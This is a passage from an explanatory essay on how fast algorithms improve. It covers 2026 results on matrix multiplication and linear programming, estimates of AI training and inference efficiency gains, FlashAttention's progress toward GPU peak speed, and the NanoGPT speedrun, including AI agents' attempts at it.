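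Pass then repeats the trick in many variables, which multiplies the saving, and converts the polynomial products into matrix products. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as you like to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, better than the record of early 2026. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and with c = 1,000 about 2.251. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4 and never goes lower.

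*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon extended the result to every number system in which division works. It also showed that the same ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4, which confirmed that the approach had reached its limit. For some products of thin matrices, the paper reached the best possible exponent. Multiplying a 10,000-by-100 matrix by a 100-by-10,000 matrix, for example, takes 10 billion multiplications in the ordinary way, and the answer has 100 million entries. With the new method, the number of steps for matrices of this shape grows hardly faster than the number of entries in the answer.

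### The floor under matrix multiplication

On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can reach an exponent of 2, which people could still hope for in October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument, which works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, you could use it to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would make the networks smaller than another proof allows. So no such method exists, and the exponent is exactly 9/4.

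The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with a million rows and columns, that is about 16 trillion. Earlier lower bounds were only a constant times n², such as 2.5n². The new bound is higher than 2.5n² once n exceeds about 625.

Within two months, matrix multiplication had its largest gain in decades and got a permanent lower limit on its growth rate. Any further improvement in that rate must be smaller than every positive power of n.

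The method is still impractical. Pass describes it as galactic, with enormous constants. For the same reason, nobody had implemented even the 1990 method or its successors, to Sherry and Thompson's knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) that the November result will not directly speed up existing graphics processors, the chips that train AI models.

The floor has little practical effect either, because the software people use is far from reaching it. Most libraries still use the ordinary n³ method, which takes a billion multiplications for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, about 350 times the new bound of 2.8 million. Nobody knows how much of that gap a practical method could close. A proven exponent describes how the work grows as matrices grow without limit, which can leave the amount needed at practical sizes unknown.

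The bound also doesn't set a minimum amount of computation for AI training, even though training consists largely of matrix multiplication. A company can change its model to need fewer or smaller multiplications, or to get better results from the same ones.

### Linear programming and the simplex method

OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on November 24. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) lists it among several major results on the subject.

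Mathematicians had known since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in 1979 that computers can solve linear programs efficiently, but the guaranteed maximum number of steps depends on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts explains that if a problem's numbers take more bits to write down, the ellipsoid method may search for longer, and each step also takes more computation. If the bakery changes the price of a loaf from 2.5 to 2.500000001, it still has the same number of products and limits, but the guaranteed maximum rises. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are.

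This settles one of the main theoretical questions in optimisation, and other researchers soon drew on it. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) and *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) both cited it within the month. It probably won't make everyday solvers faster, because they usually store each number in 64 bits, so the length of the numbers rarely slows them down.

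OpenAI also published a limit on one of the oldest ways to solve linear programs. The allowed mixes of quantities form a many-sided shape. If the shape has corners and a best answer exists, at least one corner is a best answer. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that you can get from any corner to any other by following a number of edges no greater than some fixed power of the shape's size. In 2010, Kalai ran an open online collaboration that failed to settle it. OpenAI's model found shapes that disprove it.

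So a simplex method that only walks from corner to corner cannot be efficient in every case. Huiberts thinks this has limited practical relevance, because the smallest such shape has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Real solvers also do more than walk along edges. For example, they alter the constraints slightly before starting. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with this trick are efficient, so the new result about the textbook version amounts to a proof that the trick helps.

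Progress on some related problems was very fast that autumn. One such problem is finding the best strategy in games where two players take turns and chance decides some of the moves. By October 5, OpenAI had a method that runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. By November 28, Kalai had listed a polynomial-time method for games of this general kind.

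### Limits that nobody had proved

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the best-known limit on how fast SAT can be solved, turned out to be wrong. It held that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables, even when each condition involves at most three of them. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. So for any δ above zero, however small, some method needs at most a constant times 2^(δn) steps. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 variables, 2^(δn) is only 1,024, though the constant could be astronomically large.

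Many published lower bounds for other problems assume the hypothesis is true, so their proofs no longer establish anything. In a table, these bounds look like the one for comparison sorting, but they depended on the hypothesis being true.

A theoretical advance may save little computation, as the subset-sum problem shows. The problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a method that splits the numbers into two halves, lists all the sums each half can make, and looks for a sum from each half that together equal the target. It takes about 2^(n/2) steps, and for half a century nobody proved a smaller exponent for the general problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a method that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps. For 100 numbers, this reduces 2⁵⁰ steps to 2⁴⁹, or half as many, before constant factors.

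### What age predicts

An algorithm's age gives some indication of how fast it will improve. In Sherry and Thompson's sample, researchers replaced methods that take n² steps with ones that take n steps at a rate of about 0.5% a year, which gives only a 22% chance over fifty years. If the same kinds of people keep working on an old problem with the same kinds of tools, the best guess is that they won't improve the algorithm next year.

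An algorithm's age is a much weaker guide to how far it is from its limit. Between 1990 and early 2026, the exponent of matrix multiplication fell from 2.3755 to 2.3712. We now know that it could fall to 2.25, so 36 years of expert work had covered about 3% of the distance that remained in 1990. The main obstacle must have been the researchers' approach, because the older methods stalled at 2.37, well above that limit. Maier suggests instead that they stalled because researchers were aiming for 2, which was impossible.

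AI models can also restart progress on stalled problems quickly. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions, and the results it selected for publication took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute each, according to 凤凰网. The published papers fall into 375 groups, so most of the questions probably yielded nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. Even so, this is a better success rate than the record of these problems would have suggested.

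A matching lower bound is much stronger evidence of a ceiling than any number of failed attempts, because it also rules out methods nobody has thought of yet. The exponent of matrix multiplication has had a matching lower bound since November, but AI training has none.

A new method does not always have large gains ahead of it. Algorithms for building an optimal binary search tree went from exponential time to their best known growth rate within a single year. People often expect large further gains in AI because the field is new, but how fast AI methods have improved and how far they are from any limit that can be calculated are better guides to how much room they have left.

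## How much more efficient have AI methods become so far?

By most estimates, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold every year. Epoch AI's 2026 review gives a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Even 2x a year is far faster than the median textbook algorithm, which improved by 6% to 28% a year depending on the size of the problem. But the estimates are rough, and a large part of the gain seems to come from better training data.

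### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 analysis for OpenAI is the simplest measurement because it compares the compute used in individual training runs. The target was AlexNet's accuracy, which meant the right label had to be among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images.

| Model | Date | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
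| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25x |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44x |

A 44x gain in seven years is a doubling about every 15 months. Transistor density, which doubles about every two years, would have risen roughly 11x in that time. The last doubling, from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet, took almost two years, but progress was about as slow between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, so the figures don't show a clear slowdown.

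Efficiency on some other tasks improved faster over shorter periods. In 2017 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a 2014 system at English-to-French translation with 61x less training compute. AlphaZero used 8x less training compute to match a Go program from a year earlier.

These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. They also start from a task a machine could already do. AlexNet was itself a big advance, and Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities like AlexNet's usually represent more conceptual progress than the efficiency gains that follow.

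### How a scaling law gives a rate of progress

Few people have retrained old language models at modern scale, so researchers mostly infer progress from published results. For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models tested on standard texts. About 231 of them had the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and loss that the analysis needed.

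The analysis starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's loss L:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. On its own, the formula doesn't account for better methods, because it gives the same loss for two models with the same N and D, whether they date from 2014 or 2023.

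Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date, so the same amount of text counts for more in a 2023 model than in a 2014 one. They chose the growth rates that best fit the recorded losses.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency multiply. Suppose data efficiency doubles every 12 months and parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months. After two years, data efficiency has risen 4x and parameter efficiency 2x, so effective compute has risen 8x. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months.

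The real fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* reports a wider 90% interval, from 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, efficiency would grow about 190x if it doubled every 14.3 months and about 17 million times if it doubled every 4.5 months.

The best-known figure from this work, a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, is extrapolated from the trend. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x. To observe a gain that large, someone in 2014 would have had to train a model with an enormous amount of compute. Ho and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and because some methods help only at large scale while others stop helping there. Over the same nine years, the compute that companies used grew about a million-fold, so it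 contributed more than better methods did.

The study found no sign that progress was slowing. The researchers split the data at each year from 2016 to 2020, and each time the later models had improved faster than the earlier ones, much faster for the 2017 split and slightly faster for the others. The data were too limited to detect a small change in either direction. The transformer alone improved efficiency by about 7x, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

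### Could the estimate be badly wrong?

The fit assumes that everyone who publishes a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and could cause a large error.

The estimated rate of progress is how much the loss falls with each passing year, divided by how much it falls with extra data. If the companies with the best methods can lead the market with modest amounts of data, and so don't collect more, models with little data will look surprisingly good. Extra data will then look less useful than it is, and the estimate will be too high. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the estimate will be too low.

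Whitfill tested this in a simulation where the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate by Ho and colleagues is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only the data give a data exponent β of about 0.37, whereas their fit gave about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole difference, their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Efficiency would then take more than six years to double, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 3x instead of 22,000x.

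Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A correction of nine also looks too large next to the 61x gain in translation, which came from comparing two real systems only three years apart. Still, Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, accepts in it that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the earlier paper.

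### Newer estimates of the yearly rate

Many recent estimates use a simpler method, which is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. This avoids assuming a scaling law, but each level usually has only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly 5x less training compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

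The results vary widely even after researchers discard such cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a weighted average of 60x a year across many ability levels. Epoch AI's review lists the median from the same work, which is 16x a year. The review's other central estimates for training range from 3x to 20x a year, with error bars from about 1.1x to 300x.

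At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6x a year. This is lower than the review's best guess of 10x partly because it holds training data and model size fixed, while the review's figure covers everything that reduces training compute, including better data and the later stages of training.

Epoch AI's review gives a reason to doubt that algorithms alone could account for efficiency gains of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs look fairly similar. One explanation is better data. Another is that a few changes bring larger gains as training compute grows, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found.

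Another explanation is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30x leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A company cannot use distillation to build a model better than any that exists.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, puts the contribution of the learning algorithm itself much lower. Excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, it estimates a total gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. The mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word, contributes the most, perhaps 2x or 3x. The author has no experience training language models and offers these figures as rough guesses.

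### Separating data from model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the contributions of training recipes and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe (the model's design and settings) and a public text collection. They then trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data.

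The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use pretraining loss, because a model tends to do better on text that resembles its own training data. Test scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a 12.0x efficiency gain, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. The recipe alone accounts for only about 1.24x a year.

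The data changed a lot. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on copies of the whole web, and a separate program selects the pages most likely to improve a model. Training a model that matches GPT-2 now costs about 600x less than in 2019, and rough guesses in the February post split that drop in a similar way, with 8x from data, 5x from the learning algorithm, 2.5x from using the hardware better and 6x from cheaper hardware.

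These experiments are tiny by industry standards. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses a millionth of the compute that Ho and colleagues assumed for a leading model's training run (10²⁵ FLOP). Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may be able to learn what is useful from a messy collection.

They also warn that the 3.7x doesn't capture the whole value of better model design. Much of that research made it possible to use more compute, by keeping large training runs stable or reducing the memory they need, and a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses most of that benefit.

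Gains from better data could level off differently from gains from better algorithms. A filter can only choose from text that exists, so once it reliably picks the best pages, improving it adds little. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Algorithms don't have this limit, because a good method doesn't become less useful with repeated use.

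Companies can add to the supply of text by paying experts to write new material or by having AI models generate it. Patel and Han didn't test whether generated text can extend a collection without hurting the model. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think so. Data work also suits automation, because an AI system can train small models on different selections of text and see which selection works best. Automation could bring the remaining gains sooner.

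### What attention wasted

The attention computation shows how engineers remove waste from a young method. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another's key to score how relevant the second token is to the first. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, a step called softmax, and averages the values using those weights.

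A text of N tokens has N² scores, so a text of 1,024 tokens has about a million. A model runs the whole calculation many times in parallel.

Standard programs wasted time moving these scores. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a small memory on the chip itself, which is about ten times faster. The programs wrote the full table of scores to main memory, read it back to compute the weights, wrote out the weights, and read those back to average the values, leaving the arithmetic units idle for most of this time.

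*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed most of the traffic by working through the table in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. Softmax made this difficult because it divides each number by the total for its whole row, which can't be computed from a single block. The method therefore keeps running sums and divides at the end.

Suppose the first block contains two tokens. Their scores have exponentials 2 and 3, and their values are 10 and 20. The running total is 5 and the running weighted sum is 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80. The next block adds a token with exponential 5 and value 40, which raises the total to 10 and the sum to 280. Dividing the sum by the total gives 280/10 = 28, exactly what you would get from the full row.

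In one test on an Nvidia A100 chip, the new method cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It does 13% more arithmetic because it recalculates some results instead of storing them, so it would look less efficient than the old method if only FLOP were counted.

Dao and colleagues also proved that no method that computes attention exactly can improve on the growth rate of FlashAttention's memory traffic for every size of on-chip memory. So mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit for one well-defined part of a field, even when the field is young.

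### From a third of peak speed to three quarters

The first FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of the A100 GPU's theoretical peak speed, whereas well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. The A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP per second in its matrix units but only 19.5 trillion elsewhere, so each operation outside those units takes about 16 times as long. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some of these slower operations, for example by rescaling the result once at the end instead of after every block. It also divided long texts among more of the chip's processors, and it reached 50–73% of peak speed.

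On the newer H100 chip, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the chip's maximum speed. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) explain in *FlashAttention-3* that the H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, which softmax needs. For a typical model, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications, so if the chip does one and then the other, its matrix units are idle for a third of the time. The third version computes exponentials for one block of data while it multiplies matrices for another, and it reached up to 75% of the maximum speed.

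The next chip, the B200, more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the exponential unit unchanged, so exponentials now took as long as the multiplications. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial on other, underused parts of the chip. To keep numbers from growing too large, the program subtracts the largest score so far from every score, and rescales its running sums when a larger score turns up. The fourth version also skips this rescaling when the increase is small.

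| Version | Year | Chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | up to 71% |

Since then the gains on attention have been small. According to the team's blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia's cuDNN library has adopted many of the same techniques and now runs at a similar speed. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work on attention for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The best reached 1,668 trillion FLOP per second, about 74% of peak, and beat FlashAttention-4 by at most 10.5% and cuDNN by at most 3.5%. For GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention that engineers had tuned less, the same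 approach produced code that ran up to 4.1x faster than the existing software.

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, improved on the fourth version of FlashAttention by another 7.3% on average. For some inputs, they subtract a fixed number instead of the largest score, so the program never has to rescale. In one profile, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all their idle time would make that program only about 3.7% faster.

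### A ceiling inside a young field

A program can't exceed a chip's peak speed, so one running at 71% of that peak can get at most 1.4x faster on the same chip. The transformer dates only from 2017, but engineers achieved most of the possible speedup in attention within about four years of the first FlashAttention, so even a young field can have parts that are close to their limits.

New chips do create new work, as the fall from 73% to 35% shows, but recovering the lost efficiency isn't long-run progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication problems between chips, and then returns to 60%. You could call the recovery a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but if you also count all the new chips as extra compute, you count the same improvement twice.

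The ceiling applies to one exact calculation on one chip. Engineers can get past it by changing the calculation. For example, storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 raised FlashAttention-3 from 740 trillion to nearly 1,200 trillion FLOP per second. Reducing the number of bits also has a limit, since a number needs at least one. Designers can go further by choosing a model that needs fewer attention scores. Across all of training, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that gains that don't show up in FLOP counts are fairly minor compared with those that do.

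### The falling cost of running a model

Running a trained model, known as inference, also takes much less computation than it used to for the same level of ability. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet, which came five years after AlexNet, could classify images as accurately with 18x less computation per image, an efficiency gain of about 1.8x a year.

The current estimate is that language models become about 3x more efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes this figure from *Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. At that rate, work that costs a dollar today would cost about 4 cents in three years, before any savings from cheaper chips.

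The post credits most of this to distillation. As the largest models improve, companies use them to train better small ones, which can then do work that used to need a bigger model. So the fall in running costs depends partly on progress in the largest models. If those stopped improving, small models could still catch up with them for a while, but companies would no longer get better models to train the small ones with.

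## What happens when one training task is optimised again and again?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and October 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds, a speedup of about 400x. For most of that period, each new record was typically a small gain and progress seemed to be levelling off, until the two largest cuts in the contest's history came one after the other.

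Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a fixed collection of web text called FineWeb. They all use a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on unseen text reaches 3.28 nats per token (about 4.7 bits), as if the model were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The November 2024 rules, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* page, allow at most 124 million active parameters per token and forbid changes to the data pipelines, except to the batch size. They allow all other changes.

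### What made training faster

At first, contestants mainly found ways for the model to learn more from each token. The starting program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, needed 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes. By early November 2024, the best version needed 1.7 billion tokens and 7.8 minutes. Both figures fell almost sixfold, so the best version processed text no faster than the original.

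One of these improvements was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). The proposed changes to a layer form a matrix, in which a few strong patterns can drown out weaker ones. Muon brings all the patterns to a similar strength. It does this by applying the same formula five times to each strength s:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Muon raises a pattern of strength 0.5 to about 0.77 and one of strength 0.1 to about 0.71, so a fivefold difference almost disappears. A model trained with Muon learns about 1.5x more from the same data than one trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, and training takes less than 2% longer.

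The table shows some of the largest cuts and, for comparison, one of the bigger savings from low-precision arithmetic. The later times come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Main change | Date | Training time | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernised architecture, tuned learning rate | June 2024 | 45 → 31.4 min | 30% |
| Muon | October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 21% |
| Padded embeddings, more architecture changes | October 2024 | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 32% |
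| Shortcuts between layers | November 2024 | 10.8 → 8.2 min | 24% |
| More 8-bit arithmetic, smaller attention queries | 2026 | 73.8 → 67.8 s | 8% |
| Large lookup table, new optimisers, fewer layers | 2026 | 67.6 → 39.9 s | 41% |
| N-gram hints | October 2026 | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 83% |

Changes to data handling usually saved less than low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in fewer bits. For example, a record that cut 2.3% included fetching the next batch of text while the model was still processing the current one.

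Many of the gains came from existing work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31x faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x, and these factors multiply. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, introduced an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. So the rapid early progress came largely from catching up with what researchers elsewhere already knew.

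### Did the gains level off?

The average cut per record fell by a factor of ten after January 2025:

| Period | New records | Training time | Gain | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 19 | 45 min → 179.5 s | 15x | 13% |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 57 | 179.5 → 86.1 s | 2.1x | 1.3% |
| After March 2026 | 14 | 86.1 → 67.6 s | 1.3x | 1.7% |
| Next record | 1 | 67.6 → 39.9 s | 1.7x | 41% |
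| Brunborg's run | 1 | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 6.0x | 83% |

The contest's gains slowed from 15x in eight months to a little under 2x a year. Even the slower rate was well above the 22% a year that mixed-integer solvers gained from better algorithms.

Progress was also uneven. The record stayed close to three minutes for about half a year after January 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from that period, with a rough estimate of the time each one saved. None saved more than 4 seconds, but together they saved about 28. About two thirds of this came from changes to the model and its training, and the rest from faster code.

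On a log-log plot of training time against record number, the points up to this stage lie roughly along two straight lines, the first with a slope of about −0.80 and the second with a slope of about −0.53. The clearest break is at record 12, when the contest adopted FlexAttention, a ready-made tool for writing efficient attention code.

A straight line on such a plot is a power law. With a slope of −0.53, the training time is proportional to k^(−0.53), where k is the number of records so far. This formula has no lower limit above zero, so the time keeps falling as long as people keep setting records. But to halve the time, the total number of records has to grow about 3.7-fold (2^(1/0.53)), compared with 2.4-fold at the earlier slope.

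Record 21 took 180.8 seconds, and the second line predicts half that time at about record 78 and a quarter of it at about record 288. The first halving came at record 72. Under a power law, each halving takes more records than the last, but the total speedup has no limit. Whether progress also slows over time depends on how often new records are set. If the total number of records doubled every year, training would still get about 1.4x faster each year.

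These slopes are only a rough guide, because the number of records is a poor measure of effort. Some records took much more work than others, and METR points out that nobody sees the attempts that failed. If every record took equal effort, the size of the slope would equal r, the returns to software research in models of diminishing returns. The early slope also includes the effect of that borrowing.

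The slope also depends on where you start counting. Between records 21 and 91, the average slope was about −0.67. But Karpathy's starting program already drew on years of research. If you treat that research as 30 earlier records, the same training times give a slope of about −1.14. Doubling the work would then more than double the speed, whereas at −0.67 it less than doubles it.

### The fall to 6.7 seconds

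In 2026, times fell much faster than the power law predicted. The second line predicted a time of 39.9 seconds at about record 360 and 6.7 seconds at about record 10,500. The contest reached 39.9 seconds at record 92, and Brunborg reached 6.7 seconds with the next improvement.

Brunborg's method gives the model hints from a lookup table, which lists the tokens that followed each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of text. For example, when the model has read "If you prick us, do we not" from *The Merchant of Venice*, the table can supply "bleed" as the likely next word. Long matches like this are rare but reliable, and the model learns how much weight to give each hint. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build the table.

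On passages that appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, hints reduce the model's loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. This means the probability it typically gives the right token rises from 1–3% to 83–97%. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

This resembles how counting sort avoids the limit on comparison sorting. Earlier contestants mostly made a network learn faster, whereas Brunborg moved part of the job from the network into a table. The result is a real gain by the contest's measure, but lowering the loss by looking up phrases may do little for other abilities, such as reasoning. Large models have also seen common phrases many times in training, so they would probably gain less from the hints.

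Lookup tables have uses beyond winning the contest, though. An earlier record used a smaller table for pairs of tokens, and METR traces part of that idea to Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

### AI agents on the same task

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even reproducing the contest's past improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints ranging from pseudocode to a description like a short paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, and the best recovered less than half of the speed-up people had achieved.

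Agents soon began to set records too. By April 2026 the official history listed four records set by an AI agent working with a person. Together these cut the training time by just under 4%, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. But most human records from that period were similar, and METR doesn't think four cases are enough to show that agents have fewer deep ideas. One agent found a setting that had not taken effect in the compiled code for months. In June 2026, according to a post listed on Backlist (2026), an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record by about 3%, from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds.

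A separate track of the contest tests only optimisers and counts training steps instead of time. In May 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents about 10,000 times on this track and reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

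By August the human record was about 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models by the share of the gap they closed between the starting point (about 3,290 steps) and that record. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82%. It made about half of that progress in its first day and the other half over almost eight more days, so later gains took much longer even within a single run.

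Karpathy's autoresearch experiment applied agents to nanochat, another small project for training language models. METR lists the experiment among the cases where agents made training faster on their own. The nanochat project has its own speed contest, in which a model must match GPT-2's score on a set of tests rather than reach a target loss.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeatedly tests Claude by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Gaugr's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

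That is a very large improvement in the models, but it is little evidence about whether algorithmic gains are running out. If a person can make the code 4x faster within a working day, the code had a lot of room for improvement to begin with. In the speedrun, an agent has to beat a program that dozens of people have already improved, so a 3% cut there can be harder to find than a large speed-up on code that no one has optimised yet.

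### Do the gains carry over to large models?

Some of the speedrun's gains would clearly be worth little on any other task. One record saved 0.6% by setting a limit in the attention code to match the documents in FineWeb. Another saved 0.4% by ruling out impossible next tokens when measuring the loss. Because the target and text are fixed, contestants can keep finding savings like these.

The model is also tiny, with 124 million parameters. METR notes that what helps at this size may be very different from what matters at 100 billion parameters or more, and that methods whose gains grow with scale are the most likely to carry over. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, and thought it unlikely to help the leading companies much.

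The contest's organisers concede that some of the methods probably won't scale. But they tried the October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the contest's model. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning and cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier program, so the gain was still about 2.5x at this size. The developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon. Karpathy says that many of the improvements in nanochat also came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

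The contest's fixed conditions make it narrow, but they also make its trend unusually easy to measure. The text, hardware and target stay the same, so the gain is one training time divided by another, and the code for every record is public. Estimates of algorithmic gains in leading models vary widely, partly because researchers have to separate the effects of better methods from those of better data and more compute.

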